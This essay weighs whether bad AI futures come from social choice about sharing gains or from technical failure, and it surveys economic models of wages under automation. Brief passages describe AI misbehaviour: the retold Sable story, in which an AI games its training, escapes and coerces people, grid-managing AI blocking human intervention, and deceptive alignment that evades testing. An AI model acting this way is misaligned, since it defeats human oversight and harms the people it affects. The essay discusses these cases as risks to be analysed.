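# Utopian and dystopian AI futures: is the main danger social choice or technical failure?

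## What are the two kinds of bad AI future?

Advanced AI, which many sources call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do most of the work people now do for pay. People who write about its long-run effects fear two different outcomes. In one, the machines do what their owners intend and output grows enormously, but most people get little of the new wealth and have little say in how anyone uses it. In the other, the machines do something nobody intended, people cannot stop them, and the owners suffer along with everyone else.

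A self-inflicted dystopia is a lastingly bad society in which AI does what its owners intend and the harm comes from how people share gains and power. It results from social choice, meaning what governments, firms and voters decide or fail to do about how AI is built, owned and used. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sketches one version in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on the blog Windows on Theory. Wealth inequality grows until the population splits into a permanent underclass and a permanent overclass, and the overclass, perhaps people who made their fortunes in AI, has most of the resources and political power. The economic worry behind such a split concerns the labour share, the part of national income that people earn by working; the rest goes to owners of capital. The political worry is power concentration, in which a few people gain economic,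 political or military power by owning or commanding AI. Misuse, the deliberate use of a working AI system to harm or dominate others, also belongs in this category because the system does what its user asks.

Technical failure is harm that arises because an AI system does something its developers and users did not intend. Alignment is the work of getting a system to pursue what they intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. Barak retells an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI system called Sable acquires the goal of escaping, manipulates its own training to keep that goal, and copies itself out of its developer's reach. It then makes a virus so that people desperate for a cure will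 give it computing power and physical resources. Eventually it makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans, which would happen regardless of how a country taxed its AI companies.

The line between the two outcomes is a simplification. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, which arise from how AI fits into society even though no single system behaves badly. They class power concentration and mass unemployment as systemic, and warn that most real risks will combine several causes. Gradual disempowerment falls on both sides of the line. In this scenario, humans slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, with no sudden takeover.

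### What a good outcome needs

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the world that advanced AI could bring about within five to ten years of its arrival "if everything goes right". He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works unsupervised for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at once. He thinks people could use it to defeat most diseases, lift billions out of poverty and revive liberal democracy.

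Amodei is much more confident that AI will advance science than that its benefits will be widely shared. Intelligence contributes directly to invention, whereas corruption, weak institutions and people's habits hold back economic development. Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of AI-driven technology. Ignoring population growth, that rate would raise $2,000 to about $12,400 after ten years, a sixth of today's American figure. Amodei says this will not happen by default. He is more pessimistic about politics, because he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats.

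By contrast, he mostly takes technical success for granted. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and adds in parentheses that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, looks further ahead and states his assumptions more explicitly. He supposes that people develop superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it creates. The first assumption is technical and the other two are social. If all three hold, human labour becomes obsolete and people enter a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody's efforts serve any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, distinguishes the loss of jobs, which Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, from deep redundancy, where even exercise and study lose their point because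 machines could condition bodies during sleep and edit knowledge into brains. Bostrom asks what people would live for then.

This is a question for people who have already solved the distribution problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander describes most earlier utopias as "shallow", meaning that scarcity and illness remain but the government distributes resources fairly and everyone gets good free health care. A world with superintelligence but without fair distribution would fall short of even a shallow utopia.

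So each man's utopia needs both of its halves. Amodei says people should see it as a terrible moral failure if AI enriches the developed world and does little for the rest. Utopia is also less likely than either half alone. If each half had an independent 80 per cent chance, the chance of getting both would be 64 per cent.

### Four combinations

Technical success can accompany social failure, as in the underclass scenario, and the opposite can also happen. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes a scenario in which AI systems manage electricity grids and, as returns diminish, impose longer and more frequent blackouts. Consumers respond by buying batteries, which raises demand further, so the systems take over generation at power plants and throttle battery production. By 2028 some of them block human intervention entirely. Nobody in the scenario intends this outcome, which results from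 the systems' optimisation. The *Playbook*'s estimate of the cost, which it calls conservative, assumes that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months. The blackouts would happen even if the countries concerned had shared the savings from cheap power perfectly fairly. The scenario also shows that technical failure need not be final, since nations eventually pull AI out of their critical infrastructure, though public services get worse as a result.

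Social and technical failures can happen together, and Barak guesses that an AI disaster would go roughly this way, with no single cause. He calls this a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his illustration, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it, data-centre construction slows, and AI companies keep their scarce computing power for their most lucrative clients. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack. The American government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. Some of those hidden models are misaligned and act in the outside world without authorisation. Rumours spread, China starts its own secret programme, and one side is tempted to strike first.

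| | Social success: people share gains and power widely | Social failure: a few keep gains and power |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical success: AI does what people intend** | Utopia: AI helps to cure most diseases, poor countries grow fast, democracy survives | Self-inflicted dystopia: a permanent underclass lives beside a small overclass that owns the AI |
| **Technical failure: AI does what nobody intended** | A fair society hands its power grid to AI systems, which then block human intervention | "Hot mess": job losses, hoarded computing power, misaligned models and an arms race feed one another |

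### Three kinds of dystopia

The philosopher Toby Ord has given the loose word "dystopia" a stricter meaning. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It could be extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He divides unrecoverable dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living under them want them.

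An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. It can exist because what is rational for each person may be bad for everyone. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, illustrates this with a thought experiment of Alexander's, in which everyone in a society must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but it lasts because no one can safely be the first to stop. Failure to share AI's gains could work in the same way. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, illustrates Ord's undesired kind with a race for the lowest costs that leaves most people on extremely low wages. Firms that kept their human workers would lose to rivals that did not, and the result might suit few people, even among the owners.

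Enforced dystopias, which a minority wants and imposes, are the familiar kind from Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Unshared gains could lead to this kind too, because an overclass that already had most of the wealth could pay for the means of keeping it. AI would make those means more reliable. Human officials sometimes leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to go after political opponents, and Barak worries that AI systems in government would not.

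The desired kind fits much less well. Ord's examples include a world that permanently adopts one fundamentalist religion and a world whose people deliberately replace themselves with machines incapable of feeling. Either could happen in a society that divided its income equally, so social choice can go badly wrong without any failure to share. The nearest link is what Amodei calls the opt-out problem, in which people who refuse AI's benefits might fall ever further behind and form a "dystopian underclass". But that would be a minority's choice, and he suspects the problem will fade.

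Failure to share could therefore produce an undesired or an enforced dystopia, but not automatically. People in a very unequal country can vote in a new government or rebel, and Ord's term applies only after lock-in, when those who live under a state of affairs can no longer change it. (Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* cautions that such definitions leave out cases where powerful people shape society in a certain way and keep doing so.) The threshold of "little or no value" is also harder to meet than lasting badness, and where it lies depends on one's moral theory. A permanent world of poor but tolerable lives would be a self-inflicted dystopia by the definition above, but whether it would meet Ord's standard is debatable.

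The start of such a world might not be obvious. MichaelA (2020), in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, compares Ord's categories with a common standard for a global catastrophe, under which ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage would clearly count. Some undesired or enforced dystopias could come about with little bloodshed or economic loss, so they would not count as global catastrophes by that standard. With AI, the economy might even be booming at the time.

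### Likelihood, cause and priority

Some writers think that if advanced AI turns out badly, social choice will be the main reason. This claim can mean at least three things.

The likelihood claim is that a self-inflicted dystopia is more probable than loss of control. It does not specify how probable either outcome is or how bad it would be. It is also consistent with Barak's view that a mixture of causes is more likely than any single cause.

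The cause claim is that bad outcomes result mainly from human decisions. This can be true even when humans lose control of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, expects that loss of control, so it is about as far from the social-choice camp as anyone. Yet *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compares public visions of AI, notes that MIRI blames an arms race driven by powerful incentives, and an arms race results from human decisions. Read loosely, the cause claim is almost trivial, because people build AI and could have chosen not to. It is worth arguing about only when someone names the decisions and shows that different ones would have led to a better result.

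The priority claim is that effort should go first to distribution, meaning who owns AI, who gets the income and who holds the power. It does not follow from the likelihood claim, though many people infer it from that. Suppose, with invented figures, that a self-inflicted dystopia has a 20 per cent chance and loss of control a 10 per cent chance, that the two would be equally bad, and that a government can pay for one new programme. Parties, unions and business lobbies already fight over taxes and welfare, so a programme for sharing AI's gains might reduce the first risk only to 19 per cent. If far fewer people work on keeping AI under control, the same money spent there might reduce the second risk to 7 per cent. The likelihood claim would then be true and the priority claim false, because the money would reduce the smaller risk by more. If the two effects were swapped, distribution would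 come first, even if loss of control were the likelier disaster. Priority depends on what extra effort would change, and on how bad and how lasting each outcome would be, which is why lock-in matters.

Barak points out in the Windows on Theory essay that a measure against one danger can make another worse, which the example leaves out by treating the two programmes as separate. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted firms may keep them from terrorists, but it also puts more power in fewer hands. Spreading the models widely has the opposite effects.

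## Why might the likelier dystopia be self-inflicted?

People who hold the likelihood claim seldom write out their reasons in full. In order, the argument runs:

1. AI will do much of the work that people now do for pay.
2. By default, the people and firms that own the AI will capture most of the gains.
3. Governments and other institutions adapt too slowly to change that default.
4. None of this needs a technical surprise, because the AI works as its owners intend. Loss of control needs several.
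5. So a self-inflicted dystopia is likelier than loss of control.

Matthew Butterick makes the fullest version of this argument in *Extinction-level capitalism*. He is a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several AI lawsuits, so he has a stake in the debate. He expects AI that works as intended to corrode liberal democracy gradually, even if it raises living standards at first. He thinks this risk deserves more attention than others because it "requires no additional conditions like malign actors or AI malfunction".

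His model is the mechanical tomato harvester, an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. The machine, developed at the University of California, Davis, ruined small growers because it was very productive and only growers with plenty of capital could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

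### Slow institutions

Commercial evidence supports Premise 1. Butterick points out that AI companies mainly sell their products as a replacement for labour, and he cites an estimate of $700 billion for AI capital spending in 2026. That spending reflects what investors expect, and they may be wrong. Premise 2 depends on how much income AI shifts from workers to owners.

The argument depends most on premise 3. Pessimists and optimists tend to agree that the owners would do best if governments did nothing, and that governments could do something, but they disagree about whether governments will.

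If AI caused 30 per cent unemployment, the American government's revenue would drop just as the cost of supporting people jumped. Butterick notes that in 2023 it raised 48 per cent of its revenue from income taxes and another 36 per cent from payroll taxes.

In 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most capable models. Within hours the company disabled both models for every customer. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* treats the episode as a sign that AI advances much faster than the institutions that should govern it. But it also shows that a government can change what an AI company does in less than a day. Taxing the company's owners and paying the proceeds to everyone else would take longer, and the owners would resist.

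For the dystopia to last, though, institutions must fail permanently, not just adapt slowly. Butterick himself says that industrial capitalism rose in the 19th century and that redistribution followed in the 20th. If each election brought a one in ten chance of adequate reform (an invented figure), the chance of no reform would be 35 per cent after ten elections and 12 per cent after twenty. Reform would therefore become likely over time, unless inequality itself made it harder. Butterick thinks it would, because citizens who lose their economic relevance also lose their political relevance. Premise 3 depends on that claim, which is much more contestable than the observation that governments are slow.

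### Counting surprises

The final step of the argument relies on the rule that adding conditions to a story cannot make it more likely. For example, "AI takes the jobs and then escapes" cannot be more probable than "AI takes the jobs". But loss of control, as in the power-grid scenario, is a separate story rather than the same one with added conditions, so the rule doesn't show that it is less likely.

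Comparing the likelihood of two stories requires estimating how likely each condition is, as well as counting the conditions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first three premises have chances of 80, 70 and 40 per cent, each given the ones before it. The chance that all three hold is about 22 per cent. Loss of control might need four things: someone builds advanced AI, it acquires harmful goals, testers miss them, and it gains enough power to resist correction. If each had an 80 per cent chance, given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent, which is higher even though there are more conditions.

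Premise 4 also omits that AI will work as intended only if somebody has solved alignment or found another way to keep very capable systems under control. Anyone who thinks this is easy would be surprised by loss of control, while MIRI, which thinks it is extremely hard, would be surprised by obedient superintelligence. The premise therefore assumes much of what the two camps dispute. It also counts only technical surprises, even though it would be surprising if voters in dozens of democracies lived in poverty beside enormous wealth for decades and never managed to tax it.

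The remaining argument is from precedent. Machines have often enriched their owners at other people's expense, but none has yet taken lasting control away from people, so it is reasonable to think the first outcome is likelier. But societies have also recovered from such harms, and no earlier machine could do most paid work, so precedent is a weaker guide to AI than to a machine like the tomato harvester.

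### From Hawking to Schneier

The physicist Stephen Hawking raised the problem of distribution in 2015 while answering Reddit users' questions. In the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015), which collects some of his answers, he says everyone could enjoy "luxurious leisure" if people shared the wealth machines produced, but most people could end up "miserably poor" if the machines' owners successfully lobbied against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome.

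Hawking did not say that capitalism was a greater danger than AI itself, but the press soon reported his remark that way, as in Mic's *Stephen Hawking Says Capitalism Is Way Scarier Than the Robot Takeover*. In the same session he warned that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could harm people without malice, as someone in charge of a hydroelectric project might flood an anthill, and he wanted research on the problem to start at once. In his remark about wealth, he made neither the likelihood claim nor the priority claim, only a conditional version of the cause claim: if most people end up poor in a world of abundant machines, the reason will be lobbying by the machines' owners.

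In 2021, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang came closer to arguing that a self-inflicted dystopia is more likely. He said on Ezra Klein's podcast that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". This is a claim about causes, and strictly about what people fear, so it doesn't settle how probable any outcome is. The argument about likelihood also depends on an essay he published in the New Yorker at about the same time. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, the essay argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design better and better versions of themselves without end, becomes less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. Even if he is right, people could still lose control of AI that improved slowly.

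In 2025, Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects, predicted a dystopia that would begin in 2027 and last 12 to 15 years. According to Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027*, he blames human values, which he says AI only magnifies. Burleigh (2025), in *AI is gutting workforces*, quotes his view that capitalism is the biggest of those values and that it is all about "labor arbitrage", which here means replacing people with something cheaper. Gawdat calls the dystopia inevitable, though he also says that people could prevent it if they took notice.

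A dystopia that ended by about 2042 would be terrible for those who lived through it, but temporary. Gawdat plays down technical danger, yet he wants AI to replace the "evil people at the top", which would be safe only if somebody had already solved alignment. In the meantime, he wants governments to regulate how people use AI, not how it is designed. He compares this to punishing people who kill with a hammer instead of trying to design a hammer that cannot kill, which assumes that a person always controls the AI.

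In an interview described in *Most AI Problems Are Really Capitalism Problems* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says that many of people's problems with AI are really "capitalism problems". *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), which he wrote with Nathan E. Sanders, develops the point with the example of an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The doctor might use that time to listen to patients, or the managers of the practice might give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which one happens.

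Schneier and Sanders think that gaps in old political and economic systems are the main influence on how companies develop and use AI. They want governments to tax AI profits adequately and redistribute them, enforce antitrust law and make companies pay for the energy they use. They think that pausing research or screening new models misses the larger problem. But they do not claim that a self-inflicted dystopia is likelier than one caused by technical failure. The technical faults they discuss are everyday ones, such as mixing up facts or being tricked, and they never estimate the chance of losing control of AI. Without that estimate, their case for putting structural reform ahead of a pause is incomplete.

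Their separation is also less clean than the title suggests. They class chatbot flattery as a technological problem, yet say it persists because developers choose to train models that please users, which sounds like an incentive problem. They quote Chiang's line about capitalism in support. In the longer passage that *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* reproduces, Chiang adds that technology and capitalism are so intertwined that they are hard to distinguish.

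### AI as a normal technology

None of these writers explains at length why AI would stay under control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do so in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have profound effects over decades. The essay has shaped the debate since, and in May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson still treated "Is artificial intelligence normal?" as the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

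On speed, the essay argues that a new AI method changes little until firms build products with it and organisations rearrange their work around those products. Factories did not get the main benefits of electricity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign whole buildings around the production line. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

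The argument about control starts from the idea that growing capability gives AI systems more power, which leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop capability from turning into power, so they work on alignment in the hope that powerful systems will be benign. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from gaining much power. Engineers already know many ways to do this with other technology. They can give a program access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, audit it before use, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. These controls don't require a person to approve every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising AI in such ways.

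They think firms will mostly want these controls, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. In self-driving cars, for example, Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Where the market fails, ordinary safety regulation can fill the gap, as it did in aviation and meatpacking. They admit that this went worse with social media, where it is much harder to trace a harm to a particular product.

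Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked for them "as quickly as possible", people would stop using it long before they put it in charge of a factory. This argument works well for systems that fail openly, but less well for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves during testing and misbehaves once it has power. They call deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. Much depends on whether they are right, because a system that could fool its testers would also pass the trials meant to filter it out.

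Their optimism also rests on the view that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They predict, for instance, that it will not do much better than trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI proved far more persuasive than trained humans, it would be harder to control, because it could persuade its supervisors not to stop it.

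They have since written in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a rapid rise of superintelligence, disputes both the slow timetable and the claim about control. Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this would not make AI continuous with past technologies. That objection seems right, because a slow start would give people time to install controls but would not ensure that the controls would hold against a much more capable system.

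If they do hold, the remaining harms are those people do to each other with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor list harms including rising inequality, concentration of power, mass surveillance and heavy job losses in particular occupations. They expect these because people and organisations will use AI to pursue their own interests, and it will amplify existing instability. The Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and inequality in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, these risks are "far more important" than the catastrophic ones.

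This combines a cause claim with a conditional priority claim. They decline to put numbers on their forecasts, but they call their picture the median outcome, so they also hold a loose version of the likelihood claim. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle it. Calling the risk speculative in this sense doesn't show that it is small.

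Narayanan and Kapoor only partly support the five-step argument, however. They doubt that AI will make human labour superfluous, because they expect people to move to tasks that machines cannot yet do, and they think the social harms are serious but unlikely to be existential. The future they describe looks more like an unequal industrial country than one with a permanent underclass. Slow progress gives legislators time to tax AI as well as giving engineers time to control it, while fast progress leaves both groups less time. A lasting self-inflicted dystopia therefore requires AI to advance too fast for governments to respond, yet remain manageable enough for its owners to stay in charge. This could happen, but it depends on more specific conditions than the numbered premises suggest.

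### The optimists

Others accept that the outcome is a social choice and expect people to choose well. One is the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, whose firm invests in technology and stands to gain if AI spreads quickly. In Khosla Ventures' *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, he fully accepts premise 1, since he expects AI to eliminate most jobs in the long run. He also agrees that wealth could become concentrated at the top in "a democracy that drifts without strong policy". But he rejects premise 3, arguing that Western capitalism operates "by permission of democracy and its voters", so voters can demand redistribution and a minimum standard of living, which he suggests could take the form of a universal basic income.

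Khosla imagines annual growth rising from 2 to 5 per cent, which would pay for "transition funds" like the oil funds of Norway and other places. Over 25 years, the economy would grow to about 3.4 times its present size at 5 per cent, compared with 1.6 times at 2 per cent. More than half of the output in the faster-growing economy would then be additional, so a country could compensate the losers generously. Whether it would do so depends on politics, and Khosla mostly trusts voters to make it happen. His argument covers only democracies, and he assumes that voters keep their power over capital while they lose their jobs.

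He is inconsistent about technical failure, calling the "bad sentient AI" risk small in one passage and "probably the most significant threat AI poses" in another. But he considers falling behind China a much greater danger and opposes slowing AI development. He therefore puts winning the race first, though he would also spend heavily on safety research. Although his essay is cheerful, he writes that if societies make bad decisions about AI, "the blame will be ours to bear".

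Economists have also described AI's future as a choice, but with less confidence about the result. Daron Acemoglu complained in Prospect that the word "choice" was missing from much of the discussion of AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, well known for warning about losing control of AI, similarly calls for collective and democratic decisions about its economic effects in Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, because market forces might leave most citizens behind. His example shows that a person can worry about distribution without thinking it the likelier danger.

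In *AI Is a Choice* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Alex Imas and Mohamed El-Erian, both economists, and James Manyika, who has been a senior executive at Google, argue that AI will fulfil its potential only if workers, communities, AI laboratories, infrastructure developers and big companies all get a share of the gains. They use game theory to argue that more cooperation could make AI work for everyone. Khosla relies on voters to overrule the owners if necessary, whereas this proposal would give the owners a reason to cooperate. It is also less confident than Khosla's, since the subtitle calls the path "narrow but feasible", which implies that a society could easily miss it.

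## How could AI make the world richer and most people poorer?

Voters would have little to demand from AI's owners if AI raised everybody's pay by itself. Economists disagree about whether it would, and their answers depend on what they expect to happen as machines take over work task by task.

Suppose an insurance company buys software that assesses claims. The money it used to pay its assessors now goes to the owners of the software and of the computers that run it. The assessors look for other jobs, so more people compete for the tasks that machines cannot do, which pushes down pay for those tasks. Economists call this the displacement effect. Two other effects push pay up. Insurance becomes cheaper, so customers have money left for other things, some of which need human labour. The owners also invest part of their profits in equipment, which makes the remaining workers more productive.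 Overall, pay falls only if the displacement effect is larger than the other two combined.

Capital owners' share of income is likely to rise in any case. In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (2026), Milanovic reasons that AI will increase capital per worker and the rate of profit will not fall enough to offset this. Since shareholders are mostly well-off, inequality will rise too.

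But total pay can grow while the labour share shrinks, because total pay is output multiplied by that share. In an invented economy with an output of 100 and a labour share of 60 per cent, workers earn 60 and owners earn 40. If AI triples output to 300 and cuts the labour share to 10 per cent, workers earn 30 and owners earn 270. If the share falls only to 20 per cent, workers still earn 60.

Bringing workers' income back to 60 would take a transfer of 30, or 10 per cent of the new output. The owners would keep 240, six times what they had before AI. Keeping workers' income in step with output would mean raising it to 180, which would take a transfer of 150, half of everything the economy produces. The owners would still have three times their old income. Preventing most people from getting poorer therefore costs far less than giving them an equal part in the growth, though those in power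 might not agree to either.

### A smaller share and higher pay

The effect of more capital on the labour share depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives an example in which wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment relative to labour, so the elasticity is about two. Accumulating capital raises the labour share if the elasticity is below one and lowers it if the elasticity is above one.

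The standard production function shows how this works. With capital K, labour L and elasticity σ, and with workers and owners starting on equal shares, output is

Y = 100 × (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ.

Both K and L start at 1. The table shows what happens if capital grows ninefold while the number of workers stays the same.

| | Output | Labour share | Workers' pay | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
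| At the start | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Ninefold capital, elasticity 0.5 | 180 | 90% | 162 | 18 |
| Ninefold capital, elasticity 2 | 400 | 25% | 100 | 300 |

Workers gain in both cases. With the higher elasticity, their share halves, but their pay doubles because output has quadrupled. With the lower elasticity, the owners have nine times as much capital but earn less from it. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain this with a desert in which a few people own all the oases. Any one of them can get richer by digging another, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so plentiful that its price collapses and the gains go to everyone else.

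Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, think rich economies have worked like this until now. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. This is their main disagreement with the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely unless governments redistribute it or wars destroy it. They think he was wrong about the past, when a shortage of workers kept the owners' share between about 20 and 40 per cent, but that AI will probably end this shortage and make wealth concentrate as he described.

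### When pay falls

In the standard production function, more capital by itself raises wages unless machines are perfect substitutes for people. Wages fall only if machines take over tasks faster than owners build machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this race.

They break all work into tiny tasks and rank these by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the computing power a machine needs for each task. Machines can do the tasks below a certain level of complexity, which rises exponentially over time, and only people can do the rest. In tasks that machines can do, a unit of capital does as much as a worker. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

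While many human-only tasks remain, workers are scarce and earn more than machines do. Their advantage ends when the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the capital available and L is the labour. With ten units of capital per worker, that is ten elevenths of all tasks. Beyond that point there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people have to do work that a machine could do equally well, and competition reduces everybody's wage to what a machine earns. In one case that Korinek and Suh show, with strongly complementary tasks, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, but drop by some 85 per cent from about 83 per cent.

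The speed of automation matters because owners need time to build machines, and more machines make workers scarcer again relative to machines. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, and their parameter values imply two thresholds if some tasks always remain for people. When up to 9 per cent of the remaining tasks are automated each year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow in the long run, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 per cent, wages collapse.

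| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grow with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

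In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year, while wages fall and do not recover. Under the paper's parameters, they stay about 64 per cent below their starting level. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the four scenarios, points out that wages may decline even if some tasks are never automated.

However, the model contains no poor people, because a single representative household owns all the capital and does all the work. That household gets much richer even as its wages collapse. A wage collapse impoverishes only people who live on wages and own little, and the model can't be used to estimate how many such people there are because it leaves out how ownership is distributed.

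A resource in fixed supply leaves workers worse off. When Korinek and Suh add minerals that earn 10 per cent of income to their model, wages peak after about ten years and workers lose their advantage after 25, even under business as usual. Machines multiply until the minerals are so scarce that another machine is barely worth building. A person who does the same work as that machine earns no more than it does, and the owners of the minerals collect the difference. With the paper's figures for depreciation and savers' impatience, wages end up at less than a third of the level they would collapse to without the mineral shortage. Land could have the same effect if data centres, solar panels and people all needed it.

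Wages could still rise if machines also do research, because productivity may then grow so fast that even the lowest wage grows. Korinek and Suh think this is likely, but they also think fixed resources would likely limit such growth eventually, and they do not model the two forces together. A government could also raise wages by holding back automation. In their simulation, wages then grow exponentially, but the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have. A transfer to workers would reduce output far less, if they could rely on getting it.

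### A floor under total pay

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about pay. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, makes two main assumptions: that AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and feeding people, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, can stay as it is while everything else grows.

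Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain purely human. In both kinds of work, a worker can earn no more than the cost of the compute that would replace them. If $50,000 worth of compute a year could do a nurse's job, no hospital would pay a nurse more than that. Wages therefore stay above zero but stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers can now perform about 10²¹, equal to at most 100,000 brains. The long-run limit for computers may be 10⁵⁴ operations per second, to which eight billion brains would add a negligible amount.

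Even so, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. Restrepo proves this by imagining a zone without AI. If total wages fell below their old level, a representative group of workers could move there, produce what people used to produce, and be better off. In a competitive economy, workers would take that opportunity, so total wages cannot fall below the old level. Workers with some skills may still lose while others gain.

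Much of the apparent conflict between Restrepo's results and Korinek and Suh's comes from their different starting points. Restrepo compares the AI economy with one that has no compute. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already do 61 per cent of tasks and wages are high because workers are scarcer than machines. In their model, too, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy where machines do nothing, so workers lose everything they had gained from being scarce.

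A zone without AI would not reverse that loss, because people there would still need tractors and lorries and would have to compete for them with the AI economy. The simulation's parameters imply that the return on capital roughly triples, from about 0.16 to 0.5, so the old way of producing would become unaffordable. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if production depends on other finite resources, though he expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy as well. His floor on earnings does exist, but it may be well below what people earn today.

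He also distinguishes two routes to automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, total wages rise throughout, and people have time to change jobs. If compute is plentiful and firms lack only a working method, each breakthrough eliminates jobs at once. Workers whose tasks have just been automated can suddenly lose income, while the remaining workers earn a temporary premium until their own tasks are automated.

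### Human work and cheap goods

A common reply is that people will always want other people to do some jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, wages can keep growing even after machines can do everything, if society reserves enough tasks for people. Restrepo also expects human work to survive, but he expects the cost of replacing people with machines to limit their pay.

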